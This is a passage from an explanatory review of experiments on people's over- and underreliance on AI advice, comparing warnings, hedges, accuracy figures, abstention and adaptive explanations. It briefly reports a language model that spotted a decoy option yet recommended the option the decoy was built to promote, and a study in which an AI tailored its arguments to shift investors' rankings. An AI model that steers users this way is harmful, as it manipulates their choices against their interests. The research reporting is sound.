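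Changes in beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain the results. In the second row, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop hardly changed, yet they delegated that crop to it less. An ambiguity-averse person might do this if mistakes elsewhere made them less certain of the AI's accuracy without lowering their best guess. But that explanation would also predict less delegation in the last row, where people delegated more. Erlei and colleagues did not measure ambiguity aversion, and they warn that the two crops were similar enough for people to confuse them. A chatbot's mistakes in arithmetic might have less effect on how people use its restaurant recommendations.

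Information bias could also spread between tasks. A user who has found a chatbot helpful for one task can, with almost no effort, ask an unnecessary question about another in the same window. No experiment described here tests this.

### A spreadsheet formula and a career choice

Suppose an accountant asks an AI for a formula that adds up sales by region. The accountant's own formulas are right 60% of the time and the AI's 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, the AI alone is right 36 times and the accountant alone 6 times. Never using the AI would cause 36 underreliance errors, while accepting every AI formula would cause 6 overreliance errors.

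The accountant can also test each formula on a few rows added up by hand. If this catches nine out of ten wrong formulas, those 6 overreliance errors fall to fewer than one. The most likely error is skipping the test because the formula looks right and the task seems unimportant. Ambiguity aversion should matter little, since the test shows whether this formula works even if the accountant doesn't know how accurate the AI is in general. Asking for a second explanation after the formula passes would probably waste only a minute.

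That evening, the accountant asks the same AI whether to retrain as a nurse. They put their chance of being satisfied in five years at 55% to 65% if they stay and 40% to 90% if they retrain. Retraining has the higher midpoint, 65% against 60%. But under the alpha-maxmin rule, an accountant with an α of 0.8 gives the low end of each range a weight of 0.8 and the high end a weight of 0.2. They therefore value staying at 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 65 = 57% and retraining at 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50%. They would reject advice to retrain and accept advice to stay, even if they considered the AI equally reliable in both cases.

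No quick test can show whether either response is a mistake. If the AI has good reasons to recommend retraining, the accountant's dislike of unknown odds makes underreliance likely. If the accountant instead keeps asking for arguments and gives each one extra weight because they asked for it, they may let the AI make a choice that depends on what they want from life.

The afternoon's work could affect this decision too. If the formula was wrong, the accountant may doubt what the AI tells them about nursing qualifications, although they could check that part on a college's website.

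## Which general remedies reduce one error without adding the other?

Developers usually give every user the same protection against bad advice, such as a warning above the chat window, a hedge at the start of an answer or a figure for the system's accuracy. Users may then follow the AI less often, which is not in itself an improvement. People who follow less advice, good and bad alike, make fewer overreliance errors but more underreliance errors.

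In the first worked example, this would harm the user who gets 70 of 100 questions right alone and help the one who gets 90 right. The first user has 24 chances to underrely and 14 to overrely, while the second has 8 and 18. A remedy that makes the first user reject more right advice helps them only if the share of wrong advice they follow falls by more than 1.7 times the rise in the share of right advice they reject.

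### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue samples. A simulated AI advised them on each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

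In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI was wrong. The figure was 20% for students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for students told nothing about the AI's accuracy. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between the two informed groups was not significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the samples on which the AI was wrong.

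The information may simply have made people more careful. It does not seem to have corrected their beliefs, since uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the estimates of students who had read a figure (27% and 35%).

The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Participants who read it misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 30% for those who did not. When the third experiment repeated the comparison, the rates were 32% and 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples. So even people who had read the warning accepted many wrong verdicts on samples they would almost certainly have classified correctly alone.

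None of the warnings noticeably increased errors on samples where the AI was right. But the task was so easy that people could ignore good advice and still answer correctly. Underreliance was therefore unlikely to show up as errors, though it might on a harder task. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

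People also repeated the AI's mistake after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants misclassified 24% of the relevant samples, warned participants 15%, and participants who had never used the AI 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without the AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

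### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* describes a harder test that scored both errors. Its 400 participants answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advice on the law-school questions was right half the time. One group saw the plain advice, and the other three saw it in a modified form:

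- A disclaimer reminded users to check the answer, because the model might not know their full situation.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- The advice left out its conclusion. On the law-school questions it argued for an option without naming it, and for the jars it omitted the last step of the calculation.

The last of these is a form of cognitive forcing, or making users think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. All four groups gave their own answer first, which is another form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment measures only the added effect of leaving out the conclusion.

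On the law-school questions, participants followed 56% of wrong advice when it was plain, 44% with the disclaimer, 38% with highlighting and 37% with no stated answer. The reductions from highlighting and from leaving out the answer were significant, while the reduction from the disclaimer was borderline. Participants rejected 34% of right advice when it was plain, 29% with the disclaimer, 48% with highlighting and 42% with no stated answer. None of these changes in underreliance was significant, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a real effect.

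If highlighting changed the behaviour of the two users from the worked example by the same amounts, the first would make 3.4 more underreliance errors and 2.5 fewer overreliance errors. The second would make 1.1 more underreliance errors and 3.2 fewer overreliance errors. Highlighting would therefore slightly harm the first user, who would make 0.9 more errors in total, and help the second, who would make 2.1 fewer.

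The disclaimer seems to have reduced both errors, and was the only remedy that significantly raised the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04). But the researchers compared this ratio 12 times across the remedies and tasks without correcting for multiple tests, so one such result could well arise by chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Accuracy after advice did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

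The count of wrong advice followed also includes cases that are not overreliance as defined here. The law-school questions had five options, so some people switched from one wrong answer to another, which did not lower their score.

Leaving out the answer had a clearer downside in the jar task. The share of participants who moved at all towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%. Participants also spent much longer on advice without the answer. Some may have ignored it because they did not want to finish the calculation, as the cost-of-checking account would predict.

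A disclaimer requires almost no effort from the user, but its effect may not last. Participants saw it only four times, and the researchers warn that people who see it every day may stop noticing it.

### Hedged answers

A language model can also express doubt in the wording of its answer. For the 2024 paper *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the internet, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

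People were 64% accurate when the AI's answers were unhedged, 73% when it hedged in the first person and 68% when it hedged impersonally. Only the gain from first-person hedges was statistically significant. People without the AI did best, at 74%, and almost all of them searched the internet. Hedges may therefore have helped partly by leading people to search the internet, which was a better source.

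In an exploratory analysis, hedging led people to follow fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. With a first-person hedge, people followed 48% of wrong answers, compared with 56% of the unhedged wrong answers that the same group saw, and rejected 11% of right answers instead of 8%. Impersonal hedges had a larger effect on both errors. People followed 52% of wrong answers instead of 67%, but rejected 17% of right answers instead of 5%.

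Random hedges would do less good if the AI were more accurate. If these rates stayed the same, first-person hedges would add more errors than they prevented once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. These limits are rough, but they show why a remedy that helps when the AI is wrong half the time may do harm when the AI is more accurate.

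Hedges should work better if the model uses them mainly when it is wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to express their confidence while answering test questions in five languages. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Two versions of Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful, so their hedges were no more useful than random ones. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

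The same hedge can also affect reliance differently in another language. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They chose to rely on confident wording 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also chose to rely on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Because participants never saw the answers, the experiment measured their readiness to rely on the AI but not their errors.

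### Stating how accurate the AI is

Telling people how accurate an AI is could reduce both errors if it lowered reliance on poor systems and raised it on good ones. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with 545 people and transcripts of a 1950s American game show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and participants had to identify the one telling the truth. After judging five transcripts, they saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group, and half of the participants were told how many before deciding whether to switch.

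| AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy before advice | Switched without knowing the AI's accuracy | Switched after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI agreed. Knowing the figure significantly reduced switching to the two weaker AIs' answers but made no significant difference for the best one. Only people who didn't know the figure ended up less accurate with the weakest AI than they had been on their own.

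Disclosure reduced overreliance on a bad system but not underreliance on a good one. Someone who is right 37% of the time should adopt the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time, unless they can tell when the AI is wrong. If participants' mistakes were independent of the best AI's, the two would have disagreed on about 65% of transcripts, and participants would have switched in only about a third of those disagreements.

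The figure probably had no effect because participants learned nothing new from it. Those who had not seen it already expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. Participants were also about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only 37% of them were right. They would also have needed to know their own accuracy to see that they should switch.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

Designers can also help users check an answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw three relevant passages instead of the full article accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Both rates changed by 7 percentage points, so the passages would reduce total errors only if more than half of the AI's answers were wrong.

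AI explanations did the reverse. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would make about 8 errors per 100 answers with explanations, 11 with the full article and 16 with the passages. Explanations would lead to the fewest errors even though they help people least in catching the AI's mistakes. The passages could still be better where accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

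### Advice that prompts reflection

Some designs replace advice with questions that help users reach their own conclusion. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a behavioural research organisation, compared this approach with direct advice in a trial with 3,793 British and American adults. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gives the results for four biases:

- The sunk-cost fallacy is letting money already spent affect a choice. Participants could keep a hotel meeting room they had paid for or move to a better room that was free.
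- Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result. Participants chose between two taxi routes after the more reliable one had gone well or badly.
- For anchoring, participants estimated daily births in the United States after considering either 100 or 50,000.
- The decoy effect occurs when an inferior option makes a similar one look better. Participants chose a magazine subscription with or without such an option.

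One group had no AI. Two others had to consult a language model before answering, and it either gave direct advice or asked reflective questions. A fourth group could consult it if they wished. The table shows the size of each bias for the first three groups, with the figures for reflective questions calculated from BIT's regression results:

| Bias | Measure | No AI | Direct advice | Reflective questions |
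|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Increase in people keeping the hotel room after paying more upfront | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | Increase in people choosing the less reliable route after bad luck | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate with the higher number | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect | Fall in people choosing the cheap subscription when the decoy is present | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

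Direct advice significantly reduced the first three biases but tripled the last. In BIT's own tests, the model sometimes identified the decoy and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote. Reflective questions had no significant effect on any of the four biases, but they made people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, though neither version had a correct answer.

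The pattern suggests that people followed direct advice whether it was good or bad, and that reflective questions weakened the influence of both kinds. But BIT did not record first answers or deliberately vary the quality of the advice, so the trial did not measure overreliance or underreliance. Also, only 65% of participants who received reflective questions finished, compared with 94% of those without the AI. BIT warns that, under worst-case assumptions, this dropout could greatly weaken or reverse some of the results.

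### Average effects

Each pair of figures in the table below gives the rate without the remedy, then the rate with it. The rates are not comparable between experiments, because the tasks and the ways of counting errors differ.

| Remedy | Design | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of recommendations are wrong" | Vicente and Matute, first experiment; easy task, no first answer | 29% → 13% | 5% → 7% |
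| General warning | Second experiment; same task | 30% → 17% | 6% → 6% |
| General warning | Third experiment; same task | 35% → 32% | 3% → 5% |
| Disclaimer | *To Rely or Not to Rely?*; law-school questions, own answer first | 56% → 44% | 34% → 29% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Same questions | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48% |
| Argument without the answer | Same questions | 56% → 37% | 34% → 42% |
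| Calculation without the answer | Same participants; jars | 85% → 57% | 9% → 33% |
| First-person hedge | Kim and colleagues; medical questions, no first answer | 56% → 48% | 8% → 11% |
| Impersonal hedge | Same questions | 67% → 52% | 5% → 17% |
| Accuracy figure | Bhattacharya and colleagues; game show, own answer first | Less switching to weak AIs | No clear change with the best AI |
| Passages instead of the full article | Irons and colleagues; checking an AI's answers | 26% → 19% | 9% → 16% |
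| Explanation instead of the full article | Same task | 26% → 60% | 9% → 2% |
| Reflective questions | BIT; everyday decisions, no first answer | Not measured | Not measured |

For the warning experiments, the last column shows errors on samples that were about as hard as those the AI got wrong.

Most remedies that made people follow wrong advice less often also made them reject correct advice more often. A general warning doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can help only by making people use knowledge they already have. This may be why warnings sometimes worked on the tissue samples, which people could judge for themselves. When users can't answer a question themselves, a warning can only change how willing they are to follow the AI.

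### Remedies for information bias

None of these experiments measured information bias or ambiguity aversion, so how the remedies would affect either is a matter of inference.

A warning attached to the advice may stop people from following it, but it comes too late to stop them from asking for advice they do not need. A more direct remedy would be to tell users, before they ask, how much the advice is likely to help. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the message would tell a user who is right 90% of the time that the advice is unlikely to help, and would tell a user who is right 60% of the time that it could add 15 percentage points to their accuracy. Such a message might correct both mistakes people made in the Toulouse experiment, where they bought worthless advice and passed up valuable advice.

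The message would have to use the user's past results instead of their confidence. The game-show participants who had the best AI were about 60% confident in their guesses, and the AI was right 60% of the time. A message based on their confidence would have encouraged underreliance by describing the AI's advice as worthless, when following it would have raised their accuracy by about 23 percentage points.

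Some people may also want advice they know is worthless. In Eliaz and Schotter's experiment, most people paid for useless information before choosing a box, even though they knew all the probabilities. Hardly anyone paid after choosing. This suggests that asking users to commit to an answer before offering them advice might reduce unnecessary requests more than telling them what the advice is worth. But if the commitment were binding, users would also lose the benefit of good advice.

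Researchers could test both ideas by offering some worthless and some valuable advice and recording, for each kind, how often people ask for it and how often they follow it. A successful remedy would reduce requests only for the worthless kind.

### Remedies for ambiguity aversion

A precise statement of the AI's accuracy should make people who dislike unknown odds more willing to follow its advice, since under the alpha-maxmin rule, narrowing the range of accuracies they consider possible can be enough to change their decision. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes could have the opposite effect. Because it doesn't give an error rate, users may imagine a wider range and reject an AI that is more accurate than they are.

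The game-show experiment comes close to testing whether ambiguity aversion holds people back. Participants who did not know the best AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60%, which was correct. Telling others the exact figure therefore removed the uncertainty without changing the average expectation. If ambiguity aversion had been holding people back, those who were told the figure should have switched more often than those who weren't, but the two groups switched about equally often.

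This is evidence against a strong average effect, but it does not rule out effects on individuals, which could have cancelled out if some participants disliked the uncertainty and others liked it. Participants also did not know their own accuracy, which could have made them more willing to switch even before they learned the AI's accuracy.

In the house-price experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, by contrast, an accuracy figure made sellers rely more on an algorithm, though perhaps only because the figure was higher than they expected. Nguyen's trial should help separate these explanations. But its main outcome is the weight of advice, so Nguyen would have to compare the estimates with the true calorie counts to show that a precise figure also reduces errors.

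## Do remedies fitted to the user and the task work better?

The same remedy can help one user and harm another, so developers could tailor the help to each user. An assistant might advise a novice on every decision but stay silent when an expert doesn't need it, or explain its answers only to people who distrust it. The few experiments on such systems are encouraging, but most are small or gave the system information that it would lack in real use. None of them measured information bias or ambiguity aversion.

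### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

An AI system abstains when it withholds advice on a decision. Developers usually propose abstention to avoid giving bad advice, but Wolczynski and colleagues asked whether it also changes how people treat the advice they do get. They recruited 600 people for a personal-finance experiment and analysed the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a retirement account. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

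The AI advised 213 participants on all eight decisions. It advised the other 242 on six and displayed "No advice available" on two, which the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. These 242 participants had read that the AI would advise them only when its advice would be highly valuable. On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation for a good option they had not chosen. The main outcome was how often they switched to it.

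Participants had first rated themselves on three statements, such as "I find it easy to understand financial information". The researchers treated the 115 highest scorers as experts:

| | Self-rated experts, constant advice | Self-rated experts, selective advice | Others, constant advice | Others, selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's option (last two decisions) | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
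| Good final choices (last two decisions) | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Good final choices (third to sixth decisions) | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Selective advice raised later acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among the others. These effects differed significantly (interaction test, p = 0.016), and the difference was about 19 points after adjustment for the question, the participant's confidence and other factors. The fall among the others was not significant on its own in the main model, so the experiment does not show that selective advice lowers acceptance among people who feel less expert.

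Self-rated experts made up a quarter of the sample, so the two effects almost exactly cancel out, and a developer looking only at the average would conclude that abstention makes no difference. When the researchers lowered the cutoff for counting as an expert, the interaction was no longer significant, and when they raised it, the interaction grew. Abstention may therefore help only people who feel very knowledgeable.

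Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than increased it. When they had made a poor first choice, they initially accepted advice at similar rates (57% with constant advice and 61% with selective advice). After the point where the AI first stayed silent in the selective group, or gave extra advice instead in the constant group, acceptance was 41% with constant advice and 67% with selective advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

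### Does mental burden explain the result?

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental burden, the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own opinion. People who feel knowledgeable have an opinion to defend on every question, so they have less work when the AI gives no advice. People who feel less knowledgeable still have to solve the problem, but without help. The burden ratings fit this account, since only the self-rated experts reported less burden with selective advice.

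However, the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised the experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), about 15% of the total rise. In their model, abstention has almost no remaining direct effect, but the model uses a single direct effect for everyone, so the experts' rise and the others' fall could cancel out. Participants also rated the burden only at the end, so accepting more advice may have made them remember the burden as lighter, instead of the reverse.

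The AI that gave constant advice also contradicted people more often. When the other AI would have stayed silent, this one recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, even if the participant's own choice was just as good. Over the first six decisions, it disagreed with participants about three times, compared with once for the other AI. Experts may simply have grown tired of being contradicted. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but only 55 experts received constant advice, so the test could have missed an effect.

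### What abstention did to errors

Switching to the AI's option improved a decision only if the first choice was poor. About two thirds of the self-rated experts' first choices on the last two decisions were already good, so most of their refusals to switch did no harm. Final choices are more informative than refusals, since the advice was sound and a poor final choice usually meant that someone had rejected advice that would have helped. With selective advice, the share of poor final choices fell from 22% to 13% among self-rated experts and rose from 10% to 15% among the others. This difference between the groups was also significant, though the analysis was exploratory.

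Experts benefited, but people made more poor choices while the AI was withholding advice. Over the last six decisions together, self-rated experts made about as many good choices as they would have without the withholding, while the others made nearly half a good choice fewer on average. The experiment withheld advice at random, and the advice was always sound. A real system should do better, since it would try to withhold only doubtful or unnecessary advice.

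For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how abstention affects overreliance. If abstention makes experts more receptive to advice in general, they may also accept more incorrect advice from an AI.

### When is advice worth giving?

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose a rule for deciding when an AI should speak. Advice can change a decision only if it contradicts the user, and dealing with a contradiction takes time and effort. A simplified version of their idea gives the value of contradicting someone as

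value = *a* × (chance the AI is right − chance the user is right) × *B* − *c*,

where *a* is the probability that the user accepts the advice, *B* is what a right answer is worth and *c* is the cost of considering the contradiction. Both chances apply to cases where the user and the AI disagree.

Suppose the two users from the first worked example have an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions. A right answer is worth $10, and each time the AI contradicts a user's answer, considering its advice costs 50 cents. Both users accept half of this contrary advice. The user who gets 70 questions right alone disagrees with the AI on 38, of which the AI gets 24 right and the user 14. Each contradiction is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × (10/38) × $10 = $1.32, or 82 cents after the cost. For the user who gets 90 right, each contradiction is worth −$1.92 even before the cost, so the AI should stay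 silent.

The proposed system decides this case by case, so it could still advise the second user on topics where they are weak. An AI with lower overall accuracy can be the better adviser if it is accurate where the user is not. In tests with real data but simulated users, such advisers added more value than conventional ones and avoided the losses that conventional ones caused. The abstention experiment only begins to show how real people would respond to them.

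The rule can also work poorly for users who reject too much advice. If the first user accepted only 10% of contrary advice, each contradiction would be worth 26 cents before the cost, so under the rule the AI should say nothing. This would save the user's time but leave their mistakes in place. For such users, a developer would also have to raise *a*, for example by showing them the AI's record on similar questions.

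### Choosing the form of help

A system can also vary the kind of help it gives. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the system chose one of four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request both.

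The system had learned from the answers of 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best, depending on factors such as the topic, the user's results so far and their need for cognition (a personality trait, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking).

In a test with 316 people, a system chose what help some participants got from an AI, with the aim of making their answers accurate. They did significantly better than participants who always saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. With the system choosing their help, people with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 59% unaided and 71% (15 of 21) for the AI alone. In a second experiment with 964 people, participants whose help the system chose also did better than those who got random help or explanations without recommendations.

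However, the researchers had given the system data on whether the AI was right on each question, which no real system would have. The system tended to show the recommendation when the AI was right and to offer no help when it was wrong. When optimizing for accuracy, it did not choose significantly different help for people with a high and a low need for cognition. Its advantage therefore probably came mainly from withholding the AI's wrong recommendations rather than from fitting the help to the person.

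The researchers also trained versions of the system to teach people about exercise. These versions chose different help for the two personality groups, but in the first experiment people learned no more from them than from always seeing recommendations and explanations.

Chess programs are extremely accurate, so chess offers a test without this problem. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. At critical moments, an AI either showed them the best move or only alerted them that the decision was important. Showing the move helped more at that moment, but players made more mistakes on the moves that followed. Alerts made them think harder and improved their later moves too.

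For expert players, alerts provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the recommended move, while less experienced players gained less. Alerts also give players no recommended move to follow blindly. They therefore suit skilled users with time to think, but not novices or people who must act at once.

### Adapting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) directly compared adaptive remedies with fixed ones. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed fictional patients, both with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant made 30 decisions, learned after each one whether they and the AI had been right, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with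 8% otherwise.

The adaptive system gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The first reduced underreliance and the second reduced overreliance. Showing the same explanations on every question helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

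In a further trial with 60 people and a real language model, adaptive explanations reduced underreliance at low trust from 65% to 44% and overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. That trial had no group with fixed explanations.

These are the most direct results in favour of adaptation, but most groups had only 20 or 30 people. The main comparisons also covered only moments of low or high trust. Explanations can affect whose trust becomes low or high, so the people compared may have differed in other ways.

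Low trust is also sometimes justified. In one version of the science task, the AI was right 64% of the time, while people working alone were right 67% of the time. Users had good reason to distrust that AI, and an explanation that persuaded them to trust it could have caused overreliance. The system would need to compare users' trust with the AI's accuracy, as Srinivasan and Thomason suggest.

### How could an assistant tell what a user needs?

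**Asking users** a few questions about their expertise takes less than a minute, but the answers are a poor measure of ability. On the last two decisions of the abstention experiment, self-rated experts were about 69% confident in their first choices and the other participants about 47%, but the experts' first choices were good 68% of the time and the others' 60%. Self-ratings predicted who would respond well to abstention, whereas accuracy on the earlier decisions did not. Self-ratings may therefore be a useful guide to how someone will react to advice, but a poor guide to whether they need it.

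An assistant could instead test users to see how often they are right. Buçinca and colleagues sorted people into high and low knowledge with three questions, which is too few to measure one person's knowledge well. Even someone who gets seven out of ten questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the assistant still cannot tell whether the user or the AI is more accurate.

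An assistant could also test how someone uses advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the study, while personality measures barely predicted it. A short practice round containing some wrong advice might therefore predict overreliance better than a personality questionnaire. The assistant should tell users beforehand that the round contains errors, and correct the errors afterwards.

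Similar tests could look for the two biases, by offering users advice that cannot change their decision or bets on urns with unknown odds.

**By observing behaviour.** Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers, and measured overreliance by how far these errors affected people's final work. They found five patterns of behaviour linked to overreliance:

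- People who overrelied little read the task carefully at the start, while heavy overreliers often skipped this step and copied text from the chatbot.
- Heavy overreliers kept going back to the chatbot's answers, while the others worked more independently once they had checked them.
- People who overrelied little moved around the page precisely and edited what they had pasted.
- Heavy overreliers jumped to prominent parts of the page and copied whole sections.
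- Some heavy overreliers hesitated over a false claim and asked about it, but then accepted it.

The last pattern suggests that asking questions is not always a sign of careful checking. A user with information bias might behave the same way, though the study did not test for this. Copying is also ambiguous, because copying a correct answer is sensible. An assistant that has no information about whether its answer is correct cannot identify overreliance from copying alone.

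Srinivasan and Thomason's adaptive system worked only because users reported their trust after every decision, which few people would tolerate in daily use. The researchers also tried to infer trust from the history of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their five methods scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every moment of low or high trust without false alarms. At 0.5, an assistant that flagged 100 moments of low trust might be wrong about 50 of them and miss another 50.

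### What if the system misjudges someone?

A tailored remedy can do more harm than a general one if it goes to the wrong person. The system may withhold needed advice from a novice it mistakes for an expert, or treat an expert as a novice and give so much advice that the expert ignores it.

How accurately the system must target users depends on the goal. Based on the abstention experiment's figures, selective advice would raise average acceptance if at least about 26% of the people who received it were self-rated experts, which is a low bar. But when the goal is good choices, including those made without advice, self-rated experts only broke even, so they would not offset the other users' losses. Developers should therefore start with remedies that do little harm when given to the wrong person, such as an alert that users can expand into a full recommendation.

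In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, people who overrated themselves missed most of the AI's useful corrections. An assistant that withheld advice because these users rated themselves highly would leave their mistakes uncorrected. One solution is to use a user's past results to decide whether to give advice, and self-ratings to decide how to give it. A confident user with a poor record would still get a recommendation, but only on questions where it is likely to matter.

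### Is it fair to treat users differently?

Two people who ask the same question may object if one gets a clear recommendation and the other only a hint because of a guess about their ability. Such guesses could also be less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, a system that infers confidence from wording might misjudge people writing in a second language.

However, the same treatment can affect users differently, as the first worked example shows. The objection is more convincing when the system withholds facts than when it changes their order or timing. A developer could give everyone access to the same recommendation and evidence, vary only what appears first, and check whether any group makes more errors.

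Tailoring can also be paternalistic, because the system decides what someone can handle without consulting them. A button that reveals the hidden advice would let the user choose, but not everyone would use it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for help when it was available only on request.

A system that can correct someone's judgement may also be able to steer it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 investors to rank three stocks that were about equally attractive, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the investor's own. 59.2% of investors changed their ranking when the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, compared with 35.0% when it did not, although it used the same facts in both cases.

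Investors who heard the tailored arguments felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or its advice as more correct. In an exploratory analysis, those who rated their own expertise lower felt more influenced. There was no correct ranking, so the changes were not errors, but someone could use the same method to promote a bad product.

Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. This may not be enough, since Rahman and colleagues found that people noticed the tailoring and still moved towards the AI's ranking. Having the AI abstain seems less open to this kind of abuse, because it changes when people get advice, not which arguments they hear. Giving a sceptical user only the reasons for an answer is closer to persuasion. It would be safer to show reasons on both sides and vary only their prominence.

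### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage reliance that is against a person's interests, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may. Anthropic also compares trust in an AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People can reasonably depend on a source they cannot check if it is reliable and their trust depends on its reliability.

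OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on uncertainty and says that models should express doubt when it should affect what the user does. It ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The hedging experiments support ranking confident right answers above hedged ones, since hedging led people to reject some right answers. But the ranking is the same for all users, whereas the abstention experiment suggests that the effect of giving no answer depends on the user.

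### Matching remedies to causes

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment measured the remedy's effect on a similar user or task, though it may not have confirmed the cause. "Inferred" means that the remedy follows from reasoning about the bias but has not yet been tested.

| Likely cause | User and task | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of weighing constant advice | Feels expert; many similar decisions | Advise only when it is likely to help, and explain this policy | Tested by Wolczynski and colleagues, with sound advice only |
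| Need for steady guidance | Feels inexpert; AI more accurate than the user | Advise on every decision | Tested in the same experiment; the drop in acceptance without it was not significant on its own |
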